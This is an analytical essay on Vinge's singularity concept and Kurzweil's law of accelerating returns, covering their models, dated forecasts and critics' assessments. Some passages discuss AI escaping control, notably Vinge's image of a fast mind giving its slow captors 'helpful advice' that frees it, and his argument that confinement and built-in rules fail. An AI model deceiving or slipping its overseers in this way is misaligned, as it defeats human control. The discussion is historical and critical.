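In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed the speed of the transition with Vinge on the Extropians' mailing list. The economist Robin Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that computers might supply too little of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. Hanson answered that if they came to supply most of it, growth might have a doubling time of about two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

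### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge called a mind that is like a human one but faster *weakly superhuman*. A *strongly superhuman* mind would also be qualitatively better. To show what speed alone could do, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Five years for the readers would feel like less than three minutes to the masters. Given a few years of their own time, the readers could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

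Vinge illustrated the possible limits of speed by imagining a dog's mind running very fast and asking whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might give a different result. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the singularity.

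The dog example shows that speed isn't enough to cross some gaps between minds, but not that a similar gap lies above us. Hanson argued in 1998 that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. In his replies to the critics, Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. He had also begun to take seriously a more modest superhuman, with a conscious self no deeper than a person's but extraordinarily good intuition arising from processes beneath it. Max More, who compiled the Extropians' glossary, doubted the step from human-level AI to superintelligence more than human-level AI itself, whereas Vinge had found that most people had more doubts about reaching human-level AI.

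Vinge's picture of strong superhumanity is also why he found the prospect so strange. Such minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. He thought our ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate only through narrow channels such as speech. Even immortality would be odd, because a mind that stayed the same size would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

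Vinge thought human extinction was possible, but that it might not be the most frightening outcome. Larger systems might use minds of roughly human ability as components, and some of these minds might be so narrowly devoted to their work that today we would put them in a mental hospital.

### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

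Vinge also rejected two safeguards that he attributed to Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology. The first was to confine a superhuman machine physically and study its results from outside, which Vinge answered with his house example. The second was to build strict rules into the machine's mind. Vinge believed that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

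The argument from competition works well for ordinary improvements but less well for the final step, because a country gains nothing by being the first to build a machine that treats its citizens as we treat rabbits. Competition leads all the way to such a machine only if the competitors don't know which step is dangerous, or if each believes it can keep control. Vinge expected the event to take researchers by surprise, so his belief that it is unavoidable depends partly on his belief that it will be sudden. If the takeoff were slow and the warning signs clear, governments would have a better chance of agreeing to stop.

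Competition could also make the event much more dangerous. In 1998 Vinge described two states with military programmes to create superhuman intelligence, each convinced that whichever succeeded first would win for good. As each spied on the other, the race would speed up until its final hours, when both would take very large risks. He thought this might end in extinction.

### Intelligence amplification

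Vinge thought that even if people couldn't prevent the singularity, they could influence how it began. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start. He wanted people to take more seriously the route of *intelligence amplification* (IA), which means using computers and networks to make humans more intelligent. He considered every improvement in people's access to information a small step in this direction. He reckoned that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

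He thought IA was probably a much easier way to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. His suggestions for research included:

- programs that combine human intuition with a computer's power to search for solutions
- chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers
- better ways for groups to work together over networks
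- direct links to the brain, where even 100 bits per second would be very useful to some stroke victims

Chess players took up the idea of teaming a human with a computer. Kasparov played a well-known match this way in 1998, and for some years such teams could beat a computer playing alone. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little. Chess is only one game, but this suggests that amplification may be a stage on the way to machines that work better alone.

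Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would prove clearly safer than AI, but admitted that it had not. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also carry millions of years of evolved aggression, whereas a machine designed from scratch might be more benign. In 2005 Vinge credited his friend Mike Gannis with a good version of this argument. Gannis said that if we turned ourselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and gestured to himself.

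Vinge still thought intelligence amplification might help bring about a soft takeoff, because amplified researchers would have a better chance of keeping up with events. To reduce the danger, he wanted the research to be public and its benefits to reach as many people as possible. This addresses the worry about an elite better than the worry about aggression, since giving everyone the same powers doesn't make anyone less aggressive.

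### Predicting a mind smarter than your own

In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Vinge explained the word "singularity" by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". People usually support this claim with the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally good player could predict.

People who can't predict a more capable agent's actions can still predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. An amateur watching can only guess that each player will make the move that looks best to the amateur, so in any given position he would predict the same move for both. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict that you will end up at the airport without being able to predict the turns.

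Arbital's article makes the point more exactly by comparing Deep Blue with a hypothetical program, RandomBlue. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and give each legal move a probability before it moves. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions of the next move are the same for both programs, but your predictions of the game's outcome are very different. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to do worse than you had thought, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your belief that Deep Blue is good at chess therefore contains information that your move probabilities don't.

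The reply works because we know Deep Blue's goal and the limits of the game. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, a novice can't foresee every move a strong chess program might make, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superhuman mind acting in the world would have no such limits. If we didn't know its goals, we could predict only that it would probably achieve them and that it would do a few things that almost any goal requires. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine, for example, could guess that they carried power without knowing what the power was for.

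Finney similarly pointed out that a butterfly that avoids large animals is predicting human behaviour well enough to survive many encounters with us. He was answering the common claim that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to insects. But the butterfly's instincts don't help it predict ploughs or insecticide, which may matter much more to its survival. We too might be able to predict a good deal about superhuman minds and still miss what mattered most.

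By 1998 Vinge had reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Hanson was disappointed with the outcome and complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

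Hanson was right that this weaker claim is much vaguer than an opaque wall, but it is also much easier to defend, and the chess reply doesn't refute it. The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with Vinge's own detailed descriptions of superhuman minds. He kept making it anyway, and in 2007 he wrote that events after the singularity were as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

### The signs he told people to watch for

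Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. In the 1993 version, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Computers would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably think of this period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

In 1998 Vinge offered a possible reason, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the best achievable software improves only in proportion to the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of power adds the same fixed amount, so a thousandfold increase adds only ten such steps. Vinge didn't claim that the rule was true, and he admitted that he hadn't said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

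A logarithmic law closely resembles the linear gains that Thorstad cited against the intelligence explosion. But computers still overtook the best human players of chess and Go, so such a law could slow the improvement of machines without keeping them below the human level.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described in more detail how the singularity might fail to arrive. Large software projects would collapse so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Demand for better chips would then drop because nobody could make good use of them, and Moore's law would fail even without a physical barrier. He imagined ageing enthusiasts in 2040 wandering their old people's homes and asking where the singularity was.

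He described three futures that might follow this "Age of Failed Dreams": a return to the threat of all-out nuclear war, a long and peaceful golden age, and a cycle in which civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, he worried most that humanity is running only one experiment, on one planet, and he considered self-sufficient settlements in space humanity's best hope of long-term survival. He still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future.

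The signs of failure mostly haven't appeared. The clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but the number of transistors on the best chips kept growing, and AI has created enormous demand for them. Chip companies found design work harder, as Vinge expected, but responded by employing many more researchers.

The sign Vinge got most clearly right was about how people make software. In 1998 he wrote that if programming remained a kind of engineering, with every step laid down in advance, he would bet on failure. If the most powerful systems instead came from unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years those systems might be best described in animal terms. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which get their abilities from training rather than from rules that people write. Researchers have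 to study a finished network by experiment, much as biologists study an animal.

Vinge was less successful at predicting the route to the singularity. In September 1998 he ranked four possibilities, none of which was a conventional AI project. He put a very hard takeoff from networks of many small devices first and a failure to manage the complexity of software second. Intelligence amplification tied for third with the gradual merging of people and machines into a kind of global organism.

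His other signs are harder to assess. He expected automation to replace jobs at higher and higher levels until it caused "true technological unemployment". AI now does a good deal of work that used to need a graduate, but it has not yet caused lasting mass unemployment in any country. He also thought radical ideas, which had once taken decades to become commonplace, were now taking about eighteen months. He had no measurements to support this, and joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

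In *Singular Simplicity*, published in the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum* as Vinge's 2008 article, Nordmann (2008) objected that people arrive at the singularity by following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. This is a reasonable objection to how Vinge chose his dates, which relied on a hardware trend continuing for decades, but it is less effective against his definition, since he had said explicitly that nothing need become infinite.

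By 2010, friends were asking Vinge whether the singularity was on schedule, and he told them he still expected it between 2005 and 2030. He died in March 2024. About four years of that period remain. Some current forecasts place AGI before its end and others after, though a machine that only equalled humans would not meet his definition.

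## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge used the trend in computer hardware to predict when the singularity would occur, and Ray Kurzweil built his whole case on trends of this kind. Kurzweil is known for a 1976 machine that read printed text aloud to blind people. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) explains that he began tracking technology after concluding that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong. He wanted to know what components would exist by the time a product was ready. During the 1990s he turned his models into a general theory, the law of accelerating returns.

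### How the law works

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) starts from the idea that an evolutionary process uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next. For example, DNA gave biological evolution a way to record its results, and engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. Because the methods keep improving, each step takes less time than the last, and Kurzweil concludes that the rate of progress grows exponentially. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applies the same law to both.

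A single technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off near its limits, which gives an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil calls such a technology a paradigm. When one paradigm nears its limits, engineers switch to another that is still early in its own S-curve. If each paradigm improved a thousandfold over twenty years before it stalled, five in a row would give a 10¹⁵-fold improvement in a century. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the page mean equal multiples, these successive S-curves together look roughly like a straight line.

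His main example is computing. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Smaller transistors also switch faster, because the electrons have less distance to travel, so Kurzweil reckons that each doubling in number quadruples a chip's power. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. But he thinks it describes only the fifth paradigm of computing, integrated circuits. The first four were electromechanical calculators (which the US census used in 1890), relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expects the sixth to be circuits built in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes.

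To compare very different machines, Kurzweil measures the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, adjusted for inflation. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared a mobile phone with the IBM computer he had shared as a student at MIT. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computing power per dollar.

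This long record is the best evidence for the law. It also counters the suggestion by Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, that Moore's law is just "a set of industry expectations and goals". An industry can make its own forecast come true by planning around it, but the trend began with mechanical calculators, before Moore made his forecast. Still, five paradigms include only four transitions, and an S-curve doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready when the old technology stalls.

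Critics often point out that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits that colonize a new habitat. Kurzweil replies that a technological process draws on its own growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity, which don't run out the way a food supply does. He accepts that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but by his calculations computing won't approach that limit this century.

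### How far the law extends

Kurzweil's favourite example outside computing is the human genome. In 1990, biologists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics thought the rest would take a century or more. But if the amount sequenced doubles every year, the job takes a little over thirteen years. The project finished within the fifteen years its planners had allowed.

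Kurzweil's examples may not be typical. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* sharply criticizes him for picking technologies that fit and ignoring the many that don't. The reviewer in Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) had to wait for his copy to arrive by sea. He noted that his great-grandfather would have waited about six weeks for the steamship, and that surface post was no faster a century later, although the reviewer could download shelves of text in minutes.

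Kurzweil answers in *A singularity q + a* (2005) that everything important will eventually become information technology. He expected that in the 2020s cheap tabletop devices would assemble almost any product from raw materials, molecule by molecule, so that making an object would mainly require the right file. Such devices would extend the law to books and steamships, but nobody has built one. The evidence so far supports only a law about computing and a few related fields.

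He also makes a broader claim, that the overall rate of innovation doubles every ten years. On this basis he expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. (You get 20,000 by counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000.)

Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each one, he plots how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from two billion years to fourteen years. To show that he hadn't picked events to fit his argument, he added fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same pattern.

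Much of this pattern comes from how the chart works. The gap after an event can't be longer than the time since the event, so recent events must be followed by short gaps. People also remember the recent past in more detail. A historian in 1900 who listed the telegraph, the telephone and the electric light would have drawn a similar line converging on 1900.

Kurzweil's way of describing the acceleration has confused people too. He writes that the world will make another twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and then the same again in seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, a supplement to his own book, continues the series with "and so on" and objects that it soon becomes absurd. If each interval were half the one before, as in Solomonoff's sum, progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals are roughly 12½, 6½, 4½ and 3½ years, and progress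 never becomes infinite.

### The mathematical model

Kurzweil's model of computing rests on two assumptions about *V*, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: *V* = *aW*.
2. Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power: d*W*/d*t* = *bV*.

Substituting the first assumption into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, whose solution is *W* = *W*₀e^(*abt*). This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil considers the first assumption conservative, because the gains from a better wiring method and a better processor design multiply rather than add.

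His data had a doubling time that shrank, so he added a third quantity, the amount of money spent on computing. As computers become more useful for their price, people spend more on them, and he assumes that this spending also grows exponentially: *N* = *N*₀e^(*gt*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*, which gives

d*W*/d*t* = *abN*₀e^(*gt*)*W*, and so *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*abN*₀/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)].

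This is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The last formula in the 2001 essay actually works out to an exponent in *t*², which grows more slowly. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), has the equation that leads to the solution above.)

Kurzweil then fitted a double exponential to the machines he had plotted. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his curve is log₁₀*S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. It gives these values:

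| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | about 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | about 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The curve doesn't fit Kurzweil's explanation for it very well. In his model, the growth rate rises in proportion to spending. The growth rate in the fitted curve rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2% a year, and at that rate spending would only have doubled between the mid-1940s and 2005. Yet Kurzweil describes an industry that grew in that time from a handful of projects to more than a trillion dollars a year. If the rest of the model is right, something must have offset most of the extra spending. The obvious explanation is that improvements were getting harder to find, which is what Bloom and his colleagues found when they measured semiconductor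 research.

Kurzweil has another derivation that doesn't assume that spending grows. He supposes that a network effect speeds the growth of knowledge, with each member of a network of *n* people benefiting in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. The growth equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*, and its solution is again a double exponential. He gives no measurements of this effect, so the derivation shows only that such a curve could arise in more than one way.

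### Why the date is a choice

Neither of these curves becomes infinite. Kurzweil also considered equations that do, such as d*W*/d*t* = *W*². He set them aside because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matched the data.

An exponential curve has no point where it suddenly turns upward, although Kurzweil often writes that progress is reaching such a point, the "knee of the curve". Where the turn appears depends on how many years the graph covers. If something doubles every year, a graph of its first ten years seems to turn upward at around year seven, but on a graph of its first twenty years, year seven lies on the flat part and the turn appears at around year seventeen. Because the curve itself gives no date for the singularity, Kurzweil had to choose a level of computing power that he considered high enough.

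AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), from a group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs the calculation from the book:

1. A computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do the work of a human brain, so ten billion brains amount to 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new computers will therefore perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains together.
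4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. A year's new computers will then perform 10³⁵, a billion times as many as all human brains.

Kurzweil thinks the fourth step, but not the third, will change human abilities deeply enough to count as the singularity. He sets the date for the singularity at 2045.

AI Impacts questions the threshold of a billion. A world that added the equivalent of all human brainpower every year would surely be very different already, and using that standard would put the date in the early 2030s. Raising the threshold to a trillion would delay the date by a little over six years on Kurzweil's fitted curve. The calculation also compares one year's production of computers with all existing brains, though the total stock of computers would be a fairer comparison. AI Impacts considers this a minor gap because hardware lasts only a few years.

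The figures don't agree with one another either. To get from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months, but on the fitted curve it doubles every eight to ten months. The curve reaches 10²⁶ in 2049, the same date as in Kurzweil's appendix. In the question-and-answer piece from the same year, Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy a thousand times the power of a brain by 2030, which is a hundred times the figure in the second step.

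Errors of this size matter less than they would in most forecasts. Kurzweil calculates that if he has underestimated the brain a thousandfold, human-level hardware will arrive only about nine years late, and that even a billionfold error would delay it by about 24 years. He estimates 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron in detail, instead of reproducing what each region of the brain does, so a thousandfold error is realistic. This is a good defence of his hardware dates if the doubling continues, but it doesn't help with software, for which he has no comparable curve.

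### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil also famously predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he made a bet on it. In the test, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. In 2005 he predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by about 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer by about 2020. He expected the software to come later, from reverse engineering the brain, which means working out how it operates and using the same methods in a machine. He expected good models of every brain region by the mid-2020s and allowed a few more years to combine them with the hardware.

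Kurzweil's case for the software was that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year, and that working models soon followed the data. By 2005, researchers had modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, including part of the auditory system, which Lloyd Watts simulated well enough to locate and identify sounds in real time. Kurzweil also thought the brain's basic design must be fairly simple. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, so the instructions for the brain should fit into about a hundred million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time.

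Both arguments are weak. A database can double every year without understanding doubling too, and AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never compares the speeds of software and hardware progress to show that the software would be ready in time. A short genome can still be very hard to interpret from the outside, because living cells turn it into a brain through years of growth and learning, and someone who had only the sequence would have to work out that whole process.

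Today's leading AI systems learned mainly from enormous amounts of text, and nobody built them by copying the brain region by region. Kurzweil mentioned a similar route in 2001, writing that machines would learn to read by the 2010s and could then go through all of the world's literature. But he called reverse engineering the brain the most compelling way to get the software for intelligence. In an interview for Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he still gave 2029 as the year that work would be complete. In a later statement reproduced on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he instead explained the date by pointing to growth in computing per dollar.

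Kurzweil can defend keeping the date even though the route to it changed. He has always held that the overall trend is predictable but the success of any particular project or company isn't. He compares this to a gas, whose pressure is predictable although the path of each molecule isn't. The comparison is helpful, but it makes his case look stronger than it is. A gas contains trillions of trillions of molecules that obey known laws, and no single one makes any difference, whereas advances in AI come from a much smaller number of people who copy one another's ideas and depend on the same few factories.

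### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines that he predicts will pass the Turing test in 2029, not to be replaced by them. The merger would happen mainly through nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, which he predicted would be practical by around 2030. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, scan the brain from the inside, and communicate with the neurons and with one another by radio.

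The nanobots would at first create virtual reality by replacing the signals from the eyes, ears and skin with artificial ones. They would also intercept the brain's commands to the muscles, so that the person moved a virtual arm instead of the real one. Later they would add new connections to the brain's existing hundred trillion. Kurzweil thought this approach better than surgical implants, such as those that treat Parkinson's disease, because a doctor could inject the nanobots, reprogram them and make them leave the body.

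Kurzweil argues that once people have artificial additions to their brains, the biological part of their thinking will soon be a small minority, because a brain's capacity is fixed while that of machines doubles about every year. If someone's additions matched the brain's capacity and then doubled every year, after ten years the brain would be doing less than a thousandth of that person's thinking.

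Kurzweil based his date for nanobots on miniaturization. In 2001 he estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension every decade. That trend is evidence of how small the parts might be, but a nanobot would also need a power source and a way to steer through a capillary without blocking it, and these would have to be designed separately.

The merger has a place in a much longer history, which Kurzweil divides into six epochs. In each, an earlier way of storing and processing information gives rise to a more powerful one:

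1. **Physics and chemistry**: atoms form stable structures.
2. **Biology**: DNA records the results of evolution.
3. **Brains**: animals recognize patterns and, eventually, humans build mental models of the world.
4. **Technology**: people build machines that process information outside the body.
5. **The merger of technology and human intelligence**: the singularity begins.
6. **The universe wakes up**: intelligence spreads from Earth and turns the matter it reaches into computers, at the speed of light or even faster if physics allows.

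Kurzweil expects continuity through these changes because he thinks people are already part machine. He writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", since they will descend from human designs and culture. He admits that it is harder to say whether a particular person would survive the change. If a machine received an exact copy of his mind while he slept, he would still be lying in bed, so the copy couldn't be him. Yet if doctors replaced his neurons a few at a time, he would feel like himself throughout, and the result would be the same as making the copy and destroying the original. He leans towards the view that a person is a pattern rather than a particular set of particles, but he doesn't claim to have resolved the paradox.

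### What changed in 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to his 2005 book, Kurzweil kept both dates. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he told the Guardian 2029 was still right for both human-level intelligence and AGI. He could now cite language models such as GPT-4 as evidence of progress.

Kurzweil's description of the singularity did change. In 2005 he described it as a period of extremely rapid change and dated it to the point when intelligence would be a billion times greater than that of all humans. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In the 2024 book, the singularity is the merger, in which nanotechnology connects the brain to layers of "virtual neurons in the cloud" and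 gives people millions of times the computing power of their biology. If everyone gained a millionfold, the world's total would also rise a millionfold, one-thousandth of the 2005 threshold.

Kurzweil's description of the curve also changed. In 2001 he stressed that his logarithmic graph was not a straight line, but in 2024 he described it as roughly straight, which means ordinary exponential growth. He writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had about eighteen years earlier, in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, or one every sixteen months. According to the page *Ray Kurzweil*, the gain since 1939 has been 75-quadrillion-fold, an average of one doubling every year and a half.

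This undermines the original derivation of 2045. If computing power per dollar starts from Kurzweil's fitted value for 2005 and doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 will not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until the early 2070s. Kurzweil could reply that software has improved too, and he now multiplies the hardware gains by the software gains. But he has kept the date of 2045, which he first calculated from different assumptions. To defend it on the basis of software gains, he would need to measure them and apply that measure to the threshold in the same way.

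### Why he is optimistic, and what worries him

Kurzweil calls the singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian", but he welcomes it. He expects it to let people live as long as they want and to end poverty and most disease. He also thinks the purpose of life is to evolve towards greater knowledge, creativity and love, so he regards the singularity as civilization's goal. He says his prediction rests instead on how technology advances, through many small improvements that each make money. At his speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version outsold the last, and nobody wanted one that was two generations old.

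Kurzweil also takes the dangers seriously, and groups them under genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Terrorists could engineer a virus that spreads easily and kills after a long incubation. Nanobots that copied themselves without limit could destroy living things on a vast scale. A government or a clever individual could put invisible nanobots into a water supply to spy on people's thoughts or control them.

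In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called on researchers to give up the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real but thought a broad ban would deny treatment to the sick and drive the research underground, where the least responsible people would have the most expertise. He preferred narrow restrictions. One was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture", in which a nanobot must get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. He also asked the US Congress for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to defend against new viruses.

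Kurzweil takes some comfort from the fact that defences against computer viruses have kept the damage small compared with the benefits of computers. He argues that people would respond far more seriously to something that could kill them. That may be true, but defenders of computers could learn from thousands of failures because a company can restore its files after an attack, whereas the first failure to stop an engineered plague might kill millions of people.

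His treatment of AI itself is less developed. The dangers he discusses in the 2001 essay mostly come from people misusing technology or losing control of something built to replicate itself. Yet he also writes there that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that the idea of having a hand on the plug is an illusion. He expects superhuman machines to use a trivial part of their intelligence to serve unenhanced people devotedly, because the machines will come from human civilization and respect their origins. But descent alone doesn't make a mind kind to those it came from, and humans have harmed chimpanzees despite sharing ancestors with them.

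Kurzweil argues that people who merge with the machines will have no separate group of machines to fear. This holds only if the merger keeps pace with AI. He predicts that machines will reach human-level intelligence in 2029, but that people won't expand their own intelligence a millionfold until about 2045. In between, the most capable minds might be ones that nobody has merged with. In a 2024 profile carried by the NZ Herald, Kurzweil said that we can't anticipate what something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain will do.

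## How Kurzweil's predictions have fared

Kurzweil has published hundreds of predictions for specific years, and people can now check many of them. The largest collection is in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes how he expected the world to look in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

Kurzweil (2010) graded his own forecasts for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Of the 147 forecasts, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, a figure his admirers often repeat.

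Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wasn't satisfied with the ratings he found online, so he recruited volunteers to make new ones. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the same forecasts into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the site Youtopia, assessed them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers, who supplied 3,078 ratings of 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the percentages.

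| Forecasts for | Judges | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

### Why the scores differ

Kurzweil called a forecast "essentially correct" if it was only a few years away from coming true, because his book gave dates by decade. This leniency explains little of the gap between his score and the one Armstrong's volunteers gave him. Counting those 12 forecasts as wrong lowers his score only to 78%, still nearly twice theirs.

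Most of the disagreement is about what the predictions meant. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 most portable computers would not have keyboards. One critic marked this false, presumably thinking of laptops, while Kurzweil marked it true because he counted music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He defended this by saying that chips now had two, four or eight processor cores and that each core was a computer. A commenter on Armstrong's results quoted this defence and replied that nobody used the word "computer" that way, in 1990 or since.

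Kurzweil also said his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" was true, because most image sensors had stacked circuits. In the same passage he cited a forecast that one of the main types of stacked chip would have 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

*Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in IEEE Spectrum, makes a similar complaint about a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that "by 2010 computers will disappear". He meant that they would be small enough to build into clothes and surroundings. A reader who remembers the bold wording will be impressed, and Kurzweil can defend the more modest meaning if someone challenges him.

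The scores also depend on how the judges divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers had to treat this as two predictions. They could mark the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for saying that ordinary roads would still exist.

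The volunteers may also have made mistakes. Most were LessWrong readers, and some may not have known which new devices were already on sale. Nobody checked how often they changed their minds after hearing Kurzweil's reasons. Still, two separate groups put his accuracy below 50%, and they would have to be wrong about dozens of statements for his own figure to be right. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

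### What the percentages measure

A percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of skill because it rewards caution. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score and attributes it to his betting against other people's rash claims and making very conservative predictions of his own. Kurzweil's forecasts were much riskier. Armstrong thought even 30% correct was far better than chance, but when readers asked how he had worked out the chance rate, he admitted it was only an impression.

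Hindsight also makes it hard to judge which predictions were difficult. Kurzweil said in 1999 that China would become a powerful economic player by 2009. Some of Armstrong's readers thought this prediction was obvious. Another reminded them that people had once been equally sure of Japan, whose growth then stalled for more than a decade.

Many of the predictions also depend on one another, so counting them separately can mean counting one success or failure several times. If computers keep getting faster, for example, forecasts about laptops, supercomputers and phones may all come true together. Among the failures, every volunteer in the 2019 assessment gave the lowest possible rating to five statements, all about virtual reality or simulated touch, including a prediction that an all-enveloping tactile environment would be "widely available and fully convincing".

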